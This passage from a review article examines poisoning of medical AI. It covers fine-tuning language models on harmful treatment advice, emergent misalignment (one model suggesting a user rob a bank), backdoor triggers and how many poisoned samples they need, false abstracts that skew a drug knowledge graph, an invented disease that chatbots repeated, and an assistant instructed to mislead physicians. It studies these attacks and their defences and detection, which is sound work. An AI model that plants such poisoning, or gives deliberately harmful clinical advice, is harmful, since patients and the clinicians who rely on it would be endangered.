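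The exams mostly test medical knowledge, which the poisoned models still had. Testing the models' advice would have easily exposed the attack. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 and GPT-4o recommended treatments and tests at rates that generally matched the real records. A hospital could therefore run a model on a few hundred old cases and compare its recommendations with what doctors did. A jump from 1 to 60 percent in how often the model recommended a drug combination would be hard to miss, as long as somebody counted that combination. Harmful advice confined to a rare condition would be harder to detect because it would hardly change the totals.

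When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 separate normal responses from harmful ones, its accuracy was below 1 percent. Random guessing between two equally common types would be right half the time, so the figure may instead be the share of harmful answers that GPT-4 recognised. In either case, the written justifications seem to have made the bad advice look sound.

Asking a model questions unrelated to medicine can sometimes reveal that it was trained on bad medical advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in health and several other fields, with 6,000 questions in each. The models then gave malicious or illegal advice on unrelated subjects. One trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of this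 behaviour than training on absurd ones.

A hospital could use such questions as a cheap warning test, but a clean result would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. The models trained on poisonous fish recipes gave no harmful answers to a similar set of general questions.

### Changing the weights or the wording

Yang and colleagues tested two defences for a model that has already learned from poisoned data. The first changes its weights. Fine-tuning an open model often leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. In Llama-3.3 70B, the largest of these additional weights tended to be bigger after poisoned training than after clean training. The researchers therefore replaced each additional weight x with

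x × (1 − α × e^(−x))

where α is a small number between 0.002 and 0.016. The best result was on X-rays, where the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 72 percent. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, an earlier version of the study, had reported a drop from 52.4 to 24.8 percent on the same task with Llama-2 70B. The method did less for tasks on which the attack was stronger.

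Yang and colleagues meant the formula for this defence to shrink large weights more than small ones, but as printed it does the opposite for positive weights. It shrinks weights near zero by less than 2 percent, and it isn't clear why so small a change should help. A reviewer also pointed out that nobody knows how large the weights of a clean model should be, so a user can't tell whether a model needs correcting. Yang and colleagues agreed that the method isn't yet reliable. A hospital that rents a model such as GPT-4o over the internet also can't use the method, because it has no access to the weights.

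The second defence rewords the input before the model answers. When GPT-4o did the rewording, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 42.65 percentage points on the poisoned GPT-4o and 16.87 points on the poisoned Llama-3.3. A hospital could also use rewording as a test, because a model that recommends the vaccine for one wording of a case and argues against it for another is faulty.

Rewording the input may work because the researchers used the same question for every patient within a task, so the models could partly tie the harmful answers to that exact wording, a little like a trigger. The next experiment supports this explanation: when the researchers also reworded the poisoned training examples, rewording the input lowered the success rate by only 10.46 points on GPT-4o and raised it by 1.08 points on Llama-3.3. An attacker who expects this defence can therefore largely defeat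 it with little effort.

More training on good examples is another option. Wang and colleagues studied a model that gave malicious answers after training on insecure computer code, and found that fine-tuning it on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove those answers. However, they measured malice, not medical accuracy, so a model repaired this way might still prescribe the wrong drug. Preventing the problem during training seems harder. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that no method in earlier studies let a model learn narrow bad advice without some of the harm spreading to other subjects.

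### Deleting suspicious training examples

A hospital that does its own fine-tuning can inspect the data first. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, propose a program that looks for trigger words by measuring how strongly each word pushes a model towards a particular answer. It works as follows:

1. Train a small temporary model on a balanced part of the data.
2. Take each training example labelled with the answer under suspicion, such as "hypertension". Remove one word at a time and record how far the model's score for that answer falls.
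3. Average the falls for each word over all the examples that contain it.
4. Flag the words with the highest averages, and delete every example that has both a flagged word and the suspicious label.
5. Discard the temporary model and train the real one on the remaining data.

Older defences often search for words that seem out of place, so Afane and colleagues designed attacks with triggers that fit their context. In one, the word "fever" in a list of symptoms led to a diagnosis related to hypertension. In another, the name of an invented social media app made a program classify people with a social media addiction as healthy. A third made a medical chatbot refer patients with eye problems to a particular provider. The researchers poisoned 5, 8 or 10 percent of the data. The table gives average success rates for some of the models they tested.

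| Attack | Model | No defence | With SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | DistilBERT | 94.2% | 31.4% |
| Fever | MobileBERT | 95.8% | 24.6% |
| Fever | RoBERTa-tiny | 68.8% | 28.4% |
| Social media app | DistilBERT | 100% | 44.2% |
| Referral | DialoGPT-small | 100% | 22.9% |
| Referral | Pythia-1B | 90.3% | 52.3% |

SCOUT usually did better than the four rival defences, but against the fever attack on RoBERTa-tiny, a rival called BTU brought the attack's success rate down to 24.6 percent. The search for trigger words added about 24 percent to the training time. Accuracy on clean inputs changed by less than 3 points for five of the six diagnostic programs. For the sixth it rose by 15 points, which the paper doesn't explain.

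Even in the best result in the table, the trigger worked in more than a fifth of cases, which is still high for medical use. The largest model had about a billion parameters, far fewer than the models Yang and colleagues poisoned. Afane and colleagues leave the question of attackers who know about the defence to future work.

SCOUT can also delete good records. It flags the words with the highest averages, so it flags some even in a clean dataset, and these may well be the most informative symptoms. If it flags "fever", it deletes the records of every genuine patient with both fever and hypertension, much as TRIM discarded warfarin patients who needed unusual doses. The user also has to choose which answer to examine, so a hospital without a particular suspicion would have to repeat the search for each of the 22 conditions in the fever dataset.

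SCOUT depends on finding a word that sets off the harmful answer. The data in the study by Yang and colleagues contained no such word, because the harmful answers applied to every patient.

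## An invented disease and false papers in the medical literature

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people exposed to too much blue light from screens. She published the false text on the public web, which most experiments on poisoned language models avoid doing. She wanted to show her students, most of them in medicine or psychology, how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers.

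### Four documents about bixonimania

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post studies before peer review. The first post appeared in mid-March 2024, and the papers followed on 26 April and 6 May.

Anyone who read the papers could have seen that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university and its city don't exist. The text states that the whole paper is made up, including its 50 patients. It includes thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and lists funding from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. The disease's name is also a clue, because doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry.

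Chatbots repeated false claims about bixonimania, the invented disease. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about eyelid discoloration due to blue light.

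In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, an interview in Scientific American, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. A patient with red eyelids who gave fewer hints might never have been told about it.

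The false disease also entered the peer-reviewed literature when a paper in the journal *Cureus* cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made the disease look more credible to the chatbots. This is plausible, but she doesn't compare their answers before and after the citation. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. The Italian news site L'Indipendente (2026) reported that the preprints and blog posts were gone by 13 April. They had been online for about two years.

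### Search or training

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training data. Commercial language models learn largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and she expected them to repeat its contents in their answers.

The earliest answers probably came from retrieval rather than training data, because the chatbots were repeating the claims within about six weeks of the first blog post, and developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, so it could easily find the posts. The first preprint went online only four days before the end of April, so some of the answers may have been based on the blog posts alone.

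Four documents would also be very few for poisoning pretraining, far below the 250 that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. But other sites may have copied the posts, and an invented word, much like a backdoor trigger, has no true text to compete with. Models released later could therefore have learned the word in training. According to Scientific American, several chatbots might still have suggested bixonimania in the year before the interview. By then, a chatbot could have got the word from training, a search, or both.

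Chatbots can also make up an answer about a word they have never seen. Copilot's remark could apply to almost any unfamiliar disease. Gemini's answer is stronger evidence that the posts had reached it, because it mentioned blue light, which nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests. However, the user's question might have mentioned blue light.

More tests could separate these explanations. Asking the same model with web search on and off would show how much its answers depend on retrieval. A model whose training data end before March 2024 can't have learned the word in training, so it would make a good control. Asking about a second invented disease that nobody has published anything about would show how often chatbots describe a made-up disease as real. The most direct test is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the posts and one without, but this is expensive.

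When training data is open, researchers can also count the relevant documents. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) did this for disputed medical claims in three public collections. It estimated that 46,000 documents in one of them, Dolma, support a link between vaccines and autism, or 31 percent of the documents on that topic. For the claim that ivermectin treats COVID-19, it estimated 27,000 supporting documents, or 30 percent. Searching for a single invented word would be much easier, but the companies behind Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT don't publish their training data.

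After *Nature* described the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. The quick correction again suggests retrieval or a manual fix by the companies, because retraining takes longer. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia article that calls it fake, which a chatbot should find if it looks up the name, so nobody can repeat the original experiment with this word.

### One abstract among 3.8 million

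Bixonimania had no genuine research to contradict it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, tested whether a false paper could change what software concludes about real drugs and real diseases. (This is a different team from the one that fine-tuned GPT-4o to give harmful advice.)

The researchers built a knowledge graph of 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes from the abstracts of 3,818,528 medical papers. To make such a graph, a program finds sentences that mention two of these items and uses the grammar to identify how they are related, for example that a drug treats a disease. Each relation becomes a link between the two items.

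A second program then uses the links to predict which drugs might treat a given disease. It represents every drug, disease and type of link as a list of numbers. In DistMult, one of the three methods tested, the score for a possible treatment is

score = u₁r₁v₁ + u₂r₂v₂ + … + u_d r_d v_d

where u stands for the drug, r for the relation "treats" and v for the disease, each with d numbers. The program adjusts all the numbers until links in the graph score higher than links that are absent, then ranks the drugs for each disease by score. It treats a false link like any other, so it adjusts the numbers to give that drug a high score for that disease.

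The researchers first added one false link directly to the graph. Before the change, 0.3 percent of the promoted drugs ranked first for the target disease and 1.9 percent were in the top ten. Afterwards, 48.2 percent ranked first and 64.3 percent were in the top ten. ConvE, a method in which drugs and diseases share many adjustable numbers, was less sensitive than the other two methods.

A real attacker would have to publish a paper and hope that the software extracted the intended link. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote Scorpius, a program that uses language models to produce false abstracts, and added one abstract at a time to the genuine ones. This moved 71.3 percent of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten.

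One abstract in 3.8 million is a contamination rate of about 0.000026 percent, but that rate is misleading because the average item in the graph has only about ten links. One false link is therefore roughly a tenth of the information about an average item. The 400 test pairs combined 80 of the most frequently mentioned drugs with five randomly chosen diseases each. Those drugs presumably had many links, but many of the diseases probably had few. Rare and new drugs were even easier to promote. Raising a drug's importance across all diseases was much harder, because a single abstract has little effect on thousands of diseases at once.

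The main defence was a filter that scores each link and removes those that look implausible. The researchers tested it at three levels of strictness. At the low and medium levels, false abstracts still raised the drugs' ranks substantially. The high level worked better, but it also removed many genuine links and made the graph's predictions worse. Like TRIM with the warfarin records, the filter can remove facts that are true but unusual, including the surprising new uses for old drugs that researchers hope to find in such a graph.

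The attack was less effective on larger graphs with more kinds of information, but at the low filter level it still worked well on the largest graph, which had 120,000 items.

These rankings help researchers choose which drugs to study, so a false one would more likely waste laboratory time than affect a patient directly. But a corrupted graph could weaken the programs that check language models' answers against known facts. If software builds the graph from abstracts, a false abstract could help a false answer pass the check. FAITH instead uses established medical vocabularies, which one new paper would not change.

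### A wrong word in a brain scan report

Transcription errors can introduce false medical terms without any attacker. In May 2024 Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of models fine-tuned on medical data. In one example, a model reporting on a CT scan of the head found an old stroke that the radiologist had missed. It placed the stroke in the "left basilar ganglia", which don't exist. The basal ganglia are a part of the brain that helps control movement, and the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem.

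The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that neurologist Bryan Moore noticed the error and told Google, which changed the word in its blog post without saying so. After Moore criticised this publicly, Google restored the original output and added an explanation. The caption in Corrado and Barral (2024), *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, now calls "basilar" a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data. The research paper, which has more than 50 authors, still contained the error when The Verge published its report.

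Google's explanation is plausible. Radiologists often dictate their reports, and a model trained on those reports will learn any frequent mistake in them. But Google hasn't said how many of the training reports contain the phrase, so the case doesn't show how much corrupted text was needed.

The model might also have produced "basilar ganglia" from correct training reports. Radiologists often write "left basilar" about the bottom of the left lung, and the model could have combined that phrase with "left basal ganglia". Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that he thought the error was more likely a hallucination than a typo. Google could investigate by searching the training reports for "basilar ganglia" and retraining the model with the phrase corrected.

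The same article describes an error that did not come from training data. Maulin Shah, of the American hospital group Providence, said that someone had recorded a patient's positive cancer test as negative. An AI tool that read the patient's notes then repeated the mistake.

### Outdated advice and impossible trials

A document that a model reads while answering can change the answer even if the model would have answered correctly without it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured this with advice that used to be correct. They used 317 questions whose official answers have changed. Of these, 87 are from medicine, such as whether most patients should take beta-blockers after a heart attack if the heart still pumps normally.

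The researchers counted a failure only when a model answered a question correctly on its own but incorrectly after reading one outdated document. The Llama model failed in 30 percent of cases and the Qwen model in 37 percent when they were not instructed to trust the document. When they were told to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the rates were 66 percent for Llama and 75 percent for Qwen. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own but got 74 of them wrong when given one outdated document.

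The models followed current documents in 97 to 100 percent of trials, so they could use retrieved evidence, but they were poor at judging whether it still applied. Telling them the dates of the question and the document made little difference. When the researchers gave the date the old advice had expired, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when the expiry date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

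These tests are harsher than an ordinary search in one respect, because the document was a short, direct recommendation and the model had no current document that contradicted it. A search that returns several sources would give the model a chance to detect the conflict.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on made-up evidence. They took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas.

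Without the trial reports, the models often answered "uncertain" about the altered treatments. With the reports, they mostly gave the same conclusion as for the real treatment. One model described a SIM card in a trial report as possibly a flat, absorbable material. Prompting the models to be sceptical helped only a little. For every model, the share of "uncertain" answers was on average less than 13 percentage points higher than for the real treatments. Neither a larger model nor training on medical text solved the problem.

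The questions were about what the supplied studies showed, so a model that reported a benefit from an invented drug was answering them literally. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that models should usually stick to the evidence they are given. But a patient who asks about a treatment wants to know whether it works, and a bare summary of a fake trial could mislead them.

Bixonimania resembles the invented drugs in this test. When a chatbot finds a paper about an unknown disease, its training contains nothing to contradict the paper. Its answer then depends mainly on whether it detects that the source is unreliable, and the jokes in the bixonimania papers evidently weren't enough for chatbots to do so.

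### Removing and discounting false papers

When an AI answers from retrieved documents, retracting a false paper helps if the search system removes the paper or passes on the retraction notice. But copies can remain online, as an archived version of the first bixonimania preprint has.

Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that a retraction notice should be explicit and appear in the text the model reads. The large models they tested responded much better to a statement that advice had expired than to dates alone. However, the tests used outdated advice, and models may respond differently to retracted papers. Ranking documents partly by date is a weaker remedy. When each search returned one current and two outdated documents, it reduced failures by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. It did little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. It also would not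 help against a newly published false paper.

Preprint servers could screen papers before posting them. Checking that the university existed, or reading the sentence that said the papers were made up, would have stopped the bixonimania papers, but an attacker wouldn't leave such clues. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen abstracts, 78.2 percent of the false ones passed even its strict setting. Human judges also found them hard to tell from abstracts written by people. A filter would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of a collection of 3.8 million papers, that would be about 38,000 papers.

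Journals can also check references for fakes. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit by the same researchers that flagged thousands of suspected fake references in published biomedical papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Software can catch many of these by looking up each title and identifier. It wouldn't have caught the citation in *Cureus*, because the bixonimania preprint really was online and someone had to open it to find the problem.

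Another option is to give less weight to sources without peer review. Yang and colleagues compared a graph built from a year of preprints on bioRxiv, a biology server, with a graph built from Medline, a database of mostly peer-reviewed papers. The preprint graph was easier to manipulate, and when the attack targeted one disease, this was true at every filter level. They attribute the difference to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers. But they matched the two graphs by number of items, and the Medline graph probably had more links per item, which would also dilute a false link. They inserted the false abstracts directly into both collections, so the experiment doesn't show how often peer reviewers would have rejected them.

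A stricter rule would accept a link only if two independent papers support it. A single false abstract would then have no effect, but the preprint on bixonimania and the *Cureus* paper that cited it would have to count as one source. The rule would also remove every genuine link that rests on one study, which may be all the evidence there is for a rare disease.

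## What physicians and hospital checks catch

A corrupted model harms a patient only if someone acts on its advice. In most hospitals a physician makes the final decision and may notice that a diagnosis doesn't fit or a dose is absurd. Researchers have measured how often physicians catch such errors in experiments that deliberately gave them wrong advice.

### An assistant told to mislead

Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, ran a randomized experiment with 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care (intensive care for severe brain injuries and illnesses). The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymized real cases, with a language model as an assistant. Each physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing it. The model was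 instructed to steer them towards the correct option in one condition and towards a harmful option in the other. Experts had decided by consensus which options were correct and which were harmful.

| | Sound assistant | Misleading assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The percentages cover 2,485 decisions where the assistant had a target. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected the assistant of systematically steering them. Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians.

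The assistant misled physicians because it was instructed to, not because it had been trained on corrupted data. The experiment therefore measures how well physicians resist bad advice, not how often a corrupted model would give it. A model instructed to mislead can work toward that goal throughout a conversation, which probably makes it more persuasive than a model that has learned a false fact. But the assistant also gave physicians many more chances to become suspicious than they would get from a model that is wrong about one patient in a thousand.

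Suppose corrupted training records made a model recommend a harmful treatment for 1 patient in 100. If physicians resisted such advice no better than in this experiment, about 1 patient in 200 would still get the treatment. Physicians would halve the harm, which helps but is far from a safeguard. Goh and colleagues nevertheless call human review the most critical layer of their proposed defence, at least for important actions such as changing a patient's record.

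### Wrong suggestions from simpler tools

Physicians also follow tools that give no reasons for their suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

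| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced physicians did better, but even the best group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. According to the review, a tool that gets 12 of 40 wrong is not typical of a product in use.

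Other experiments found smaller effects, partly because they made a different comparison. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones, which themselves improve accuracy. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues that compared wrong advice with no advice. It tested 457 American clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help. The biased model is probably the closest match to one trained on corrupted records, because its errors followed a pattern.

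In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants first read each X-ray alone and then saw the AI's answer. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may protect people, but the study didn't test showing the answer first. An average can also hide the harm from wrong feedback. If the tool were wrong for one image in ten, accuracy would still rise by about 11.6 points (0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 4.8), although patients whose images received wrong feedback would be worse off.

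A physician can make the same error as the AI without following its suggestion, because some cases mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured this by also running the AI in the background, with its suggestions hidden from physicians. When physicians saw a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40 percent). The difference of about 16 points could be chance. Even if it is real, most of the shared errors would have happened without the tool.

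Physicians can also miss errors caused by label noise. If a model has learned to overlook faint tumours because radiologists missed them when labelling the training images, a radiologist who checks its answer is likely to agree with it.

### Training, warnings and bad outcomes

Teaching physicians about AI doesn't remove the problem. Bihorac also describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Lahore, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers. Each then worked through six written cases. Half had access to correct AI advice throughout, and the other half to advice with planted errors in three cases. In one of these, the AI suggested the wrong nerve disease and cited a test result that the physicians had not been given.

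Physicians who received flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the other group. If all the cases counted equally and the whole gap came from those three, the score on them was about 23 points lower. Every physician took the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias, but the participants were 175 university students who imagined they were clinicians. The source of the advice seems to matter less than a warning. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice whether it was labeled as coming from AI or a human, and those with less expertise in the task were more likely to agree with it.

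Physicians may keep trusting a faulty model even after seeing that its patients did not recover. *Doctors kept trusting mistaken AI suggestions despite data on recovery*, a Russian news article (Khusainov, 2026), describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute in which 223 physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI sorted each fictitious patient into a group supposedly more or less responsive to the drug, and after each decision the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered. They often kept following the AI's classification even though the outcomes contradicted it. In one experiment, they failed to notice that the drug did nothing. Real outcomes should be even harder to learn from because they arrive later and have many other causes.

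The law may discourage physicians from overruling a model. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that researchers found physicians who do so could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

### How long a poisoned model might go unnoticed

If individual physicians miss the problem, a hospital may still find it by looking at data from many patients together. Abtahi and colleagues estimate how long this would take, using eight hypothetical scenarios based on 41 security studies. They rated their own confidence in each scenario and did not attack any models themselves.

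| What the attacker corrupts | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detection on X-rays | 6–12 months | Medium |
| A language model that advises on drugs | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating room scheduling | 3–6 months | Medium |
| A tumour classifier trained by several hospitals | More than a year | Medium |
| Health records, through staged patient visits | More than a year, or never | Low |
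| Organ transplant allocation | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive care triage in a crisis | More than a year | Low |
| A medical model sold to many hospitals | More than a year | Medium |

These figures are expert judgement, and none of the scenarios describes a real incident. The estimates also differ within the article, which gives 6 to 12 months in the summary and "12-24+ months" in the conclusion.

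The reasons behind these estimates are more convincing than the numbers. If a corrupted model misses disease in one group of patients, hospitals may mistake the pattern for the unequal care they already know about. Outcomes can take years to appear, and some patient groups are small. The United States performs only about 40,000 transplants a year, so a slight bias in who gets an organ would take a long time to distinguish from chance. Privacy law can also slow a search. American and European rules allow hospitals to analyse records for security, but according to Abtahi and colleagues, most hospitals avoid large searches across identifiable patients because they fear breaking those rules.

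The time it takes to catch a wrong recommendation should depend mainly on how soon it produces a measurable result. Blood tests would soon reveal a large overdose of warfarin, but a tumour that a model misses may not cause symptoms for years.

### Do 100 to 500 samples suffice?

The best-known claim in the article by Abtahi and colleagues is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise medical AI regardless of dataset size, usually with a success rate of at least 60 percent. They apply this claim to clinical notes, decision support and medical images, but several of the main experiments they cite involved no clinical task.

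*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on language models fine-tuned to judge whether texts were positive or negative, or whether they were offensive. With 100 planted examples in its training data, a model misjudged 92.8 percent of negative texts that contained a trigger phrase. The training set had only about 5,000 examples, so the contamination rate was about 2 percent, and the study didn't test whether 100 would be enough in a much larger set.

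The entry that cites this study also seems to mix up two experiments. It lists models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, while those of Wan and colleagues had 0.77 to 11 billion. The listed sizes match the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, but those used 6 to 260 billion tokens, while the entry gives 1 to 100 million. Souly and colleagues judged their main attack by how unpredictable the text became, so that attack has no success rate to match the entry's 60 to 80 percent.

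The article gives a range of 100 to 250 samples for models trained on human ratings. However, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) found that a backdoor generally needed about 5 percent of the ratings, or roughly 2,100, to be corrupted to last through all of training, though fewer were enough in some settings.

The entry on medical images cites the journal version of *BadNets* (2017). The 2017 version used handwritten digits and American traffic signs. It reports that the attack on digits succeeded even when only 10 percent of the training images were planted, or about 6,000 of the 60,000 images in a standard set. This is far above the range of 100 to 500, although fewer might also have worked.

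Abtahi and colleagues also cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) as evidence that contamination rates are the wrong measure. That study varied the dataset's size while keeping the rate at 1 percent, and found no consistent trend in the attacks' success. This shows that a rate alone can't predict the result. But at a fixed rate, a dataset ten times as large contains ten times as many poisoned images, so if only the count mattered, the attacks should have become consistently more successful as the datasets grew.

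The article uses repetition to explain why the amount of clean data wouldn't matter. Over three to five passes through the training data, 250 poisoned samples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures. But clean samples are repeated just as often, so repetition can't be the reason. A better explanation is that clean data doesn't contain the trigger, as discussed earlier.

The range is a reasonable rough guide to backdoors with a rare trigger, and Tamang needed only 47 images. It is much less convincing for the article's example, in which about 250 images among a million make a model miss pneumonia in one group of patients. The "trigger" here is belonging to the group, and thousands of correctly labelled images from that group contradict the wrong labels. A million images with the same mix of patients as the X-ray data used by Kulkarni and colleagues would include about 13,000 pneumonia images of patients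 under 20, so 250 wrong labels would affect about 2 percent of them. The smallest share Kulkarni and colleagues tried was 5 percent.

### Disagreement between models as an alarm

Abtahi and colleagues propose that hospitals run several models on the same patient and watch where they disagree. They call the system MEDLEY, and two of them had published an earlier version of it. It would work as follows:

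1. Choose models with different designs, vendors and training data, and keep some older versions.
2. Record how often they disagree in normal use.
3. Look for sudden increases, especially in one group of patients or one type of decision.
4. Have clinicians investigate the cases behind an increase.

A vendor's model that differs from all the others may be faulty. If all the current models agree with one another but differ from their older versions, medical practice has probably changed. Abtahi and colleagues say nobody has validated the system for detecting poisoning. They don't know how many alerts it would produce, how many would be false or how much computing power it would need.

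Overall disagreement rates can hide a fault that affects a small group of patients. Normal disagreement between expert radiologists is estimated at 3 to 5 percent. Suppose two models disagree on 4 percent of 10,000 X-rays a year, or 400 cases. If one model then starts to miss pneumonia in 20 patients under age 20, the total rises to 420. Nobody would notice, because the total varies by about 20 from year to year by chance. But if 500 of the X-rays come from patients under 20, disagreements in that group would double from 20 to 40. The increase would be obvious there, because chance variation is only about 4.

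The hospital therefore has to check the right group. It could check 100 groups, but if it investigated every increase of more than two standard deviations, it would get about two false alarms a year. It could still miss a fault in a combination of groups, such as young women with asthma.

Differences from older versions are also hard to interpret because updates change many results even when nothing is wrong, as the update to Transpara did for mammograms.

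Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they learned from the same data. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports that 71 percent of diabetes prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 used a single dataset of 768 women. An error in that dataset could appear in all of those models. The voting certificates described earlier avoid this by training each model on separate records, but a hospital that buys from several vendors can't arrange that.

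A simpler check compares the advice with fixed medical rules. Abtahi and colleagues recommend models whose output must satisfy such rules, so that a forbidden drug combination raises an alert. A rule against combining ibuprofen with warfarin would have blocked the dangerous prescriptions in the fine-tuning experiment by Yang and colleagues, whatever the model had learned. Abtahi and colleagues also give the example of a program for orthodontists that reduces a video of a smile to 13 points on the face and eight measurements, which makes an anatomically impossible result easy to spot. Neither kind of check would catch a wrong answer that is medically possible, such as a missed tumour or a dose that is 30 percent too high.

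### What an audit can check

An audit can start with provenance, the record of where each training example came from and who changed it. Goh and colleagues want documentation from developers, which for a model fine-tuned on clinical notes would name the source systems and the dates covered. The hospital's security staff would verify this before testing the model. Goh and colleagues also recommend investigating when a model fails, since the failure could be a sign of an attack. They don't report any trial of this procedure.

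Reviewers can find serious faults in published models by asking basic questions about the data. *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis* assessed 57 publications on chronic kidney disease and judged 49 to be at high risk of bias. In several, the developers calculated the outcome from measurements that the model also received as inputs, which sometimes pushed reported accuracy close to 100 percent. Another review, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, records which studies reused the same patients, so that repeated tests on one dataset don't count as independent confirmation.

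Checking provenance is less useful against insiders. Abtahi and colleagues assume the most likely attacker is someone whose job includes adding records, such as a radiology technician. A false record from that person would come from the right system, on a normal date, under a valid login. For the same reason, they reject the idea that building its own model makes a hospital safer.

Germaine and colleagues tested a gestational diabetes model on a trusted dataset, whose labels experts had confirmed, and found that ordinary hospital records had made the model look worse than it was. The diabetes study that uses 768 women's records as its example cites the opposite error, in which models built on narrow historical groups looked better than they were and their AUC dropped by 0.06 to 0.11 when they were used on real patients. A trusted dataset can also expose harmful advice that applies to many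 patients, but it won't expose a backdoor unless it contains the trigger.

A subgroup audit looks for errors in particular kinds of patients. Using one, Jeong and colleagues found that models trained on recorded diagnoses missed undiagnosed diabetes mainly in non-white people. The number of patients usually limits what an audit can detect. Suppose a retrained X-ray model misses 30 percent of pneumonias in one group, up from 20 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this increase at the usual significance level, a hospital needs about 290 pneumonia cases from that group before retraining and another 290 after it. Kulkarni and colleagues had only about 240 pneumonia cases from patients under 20 in their entire training set.

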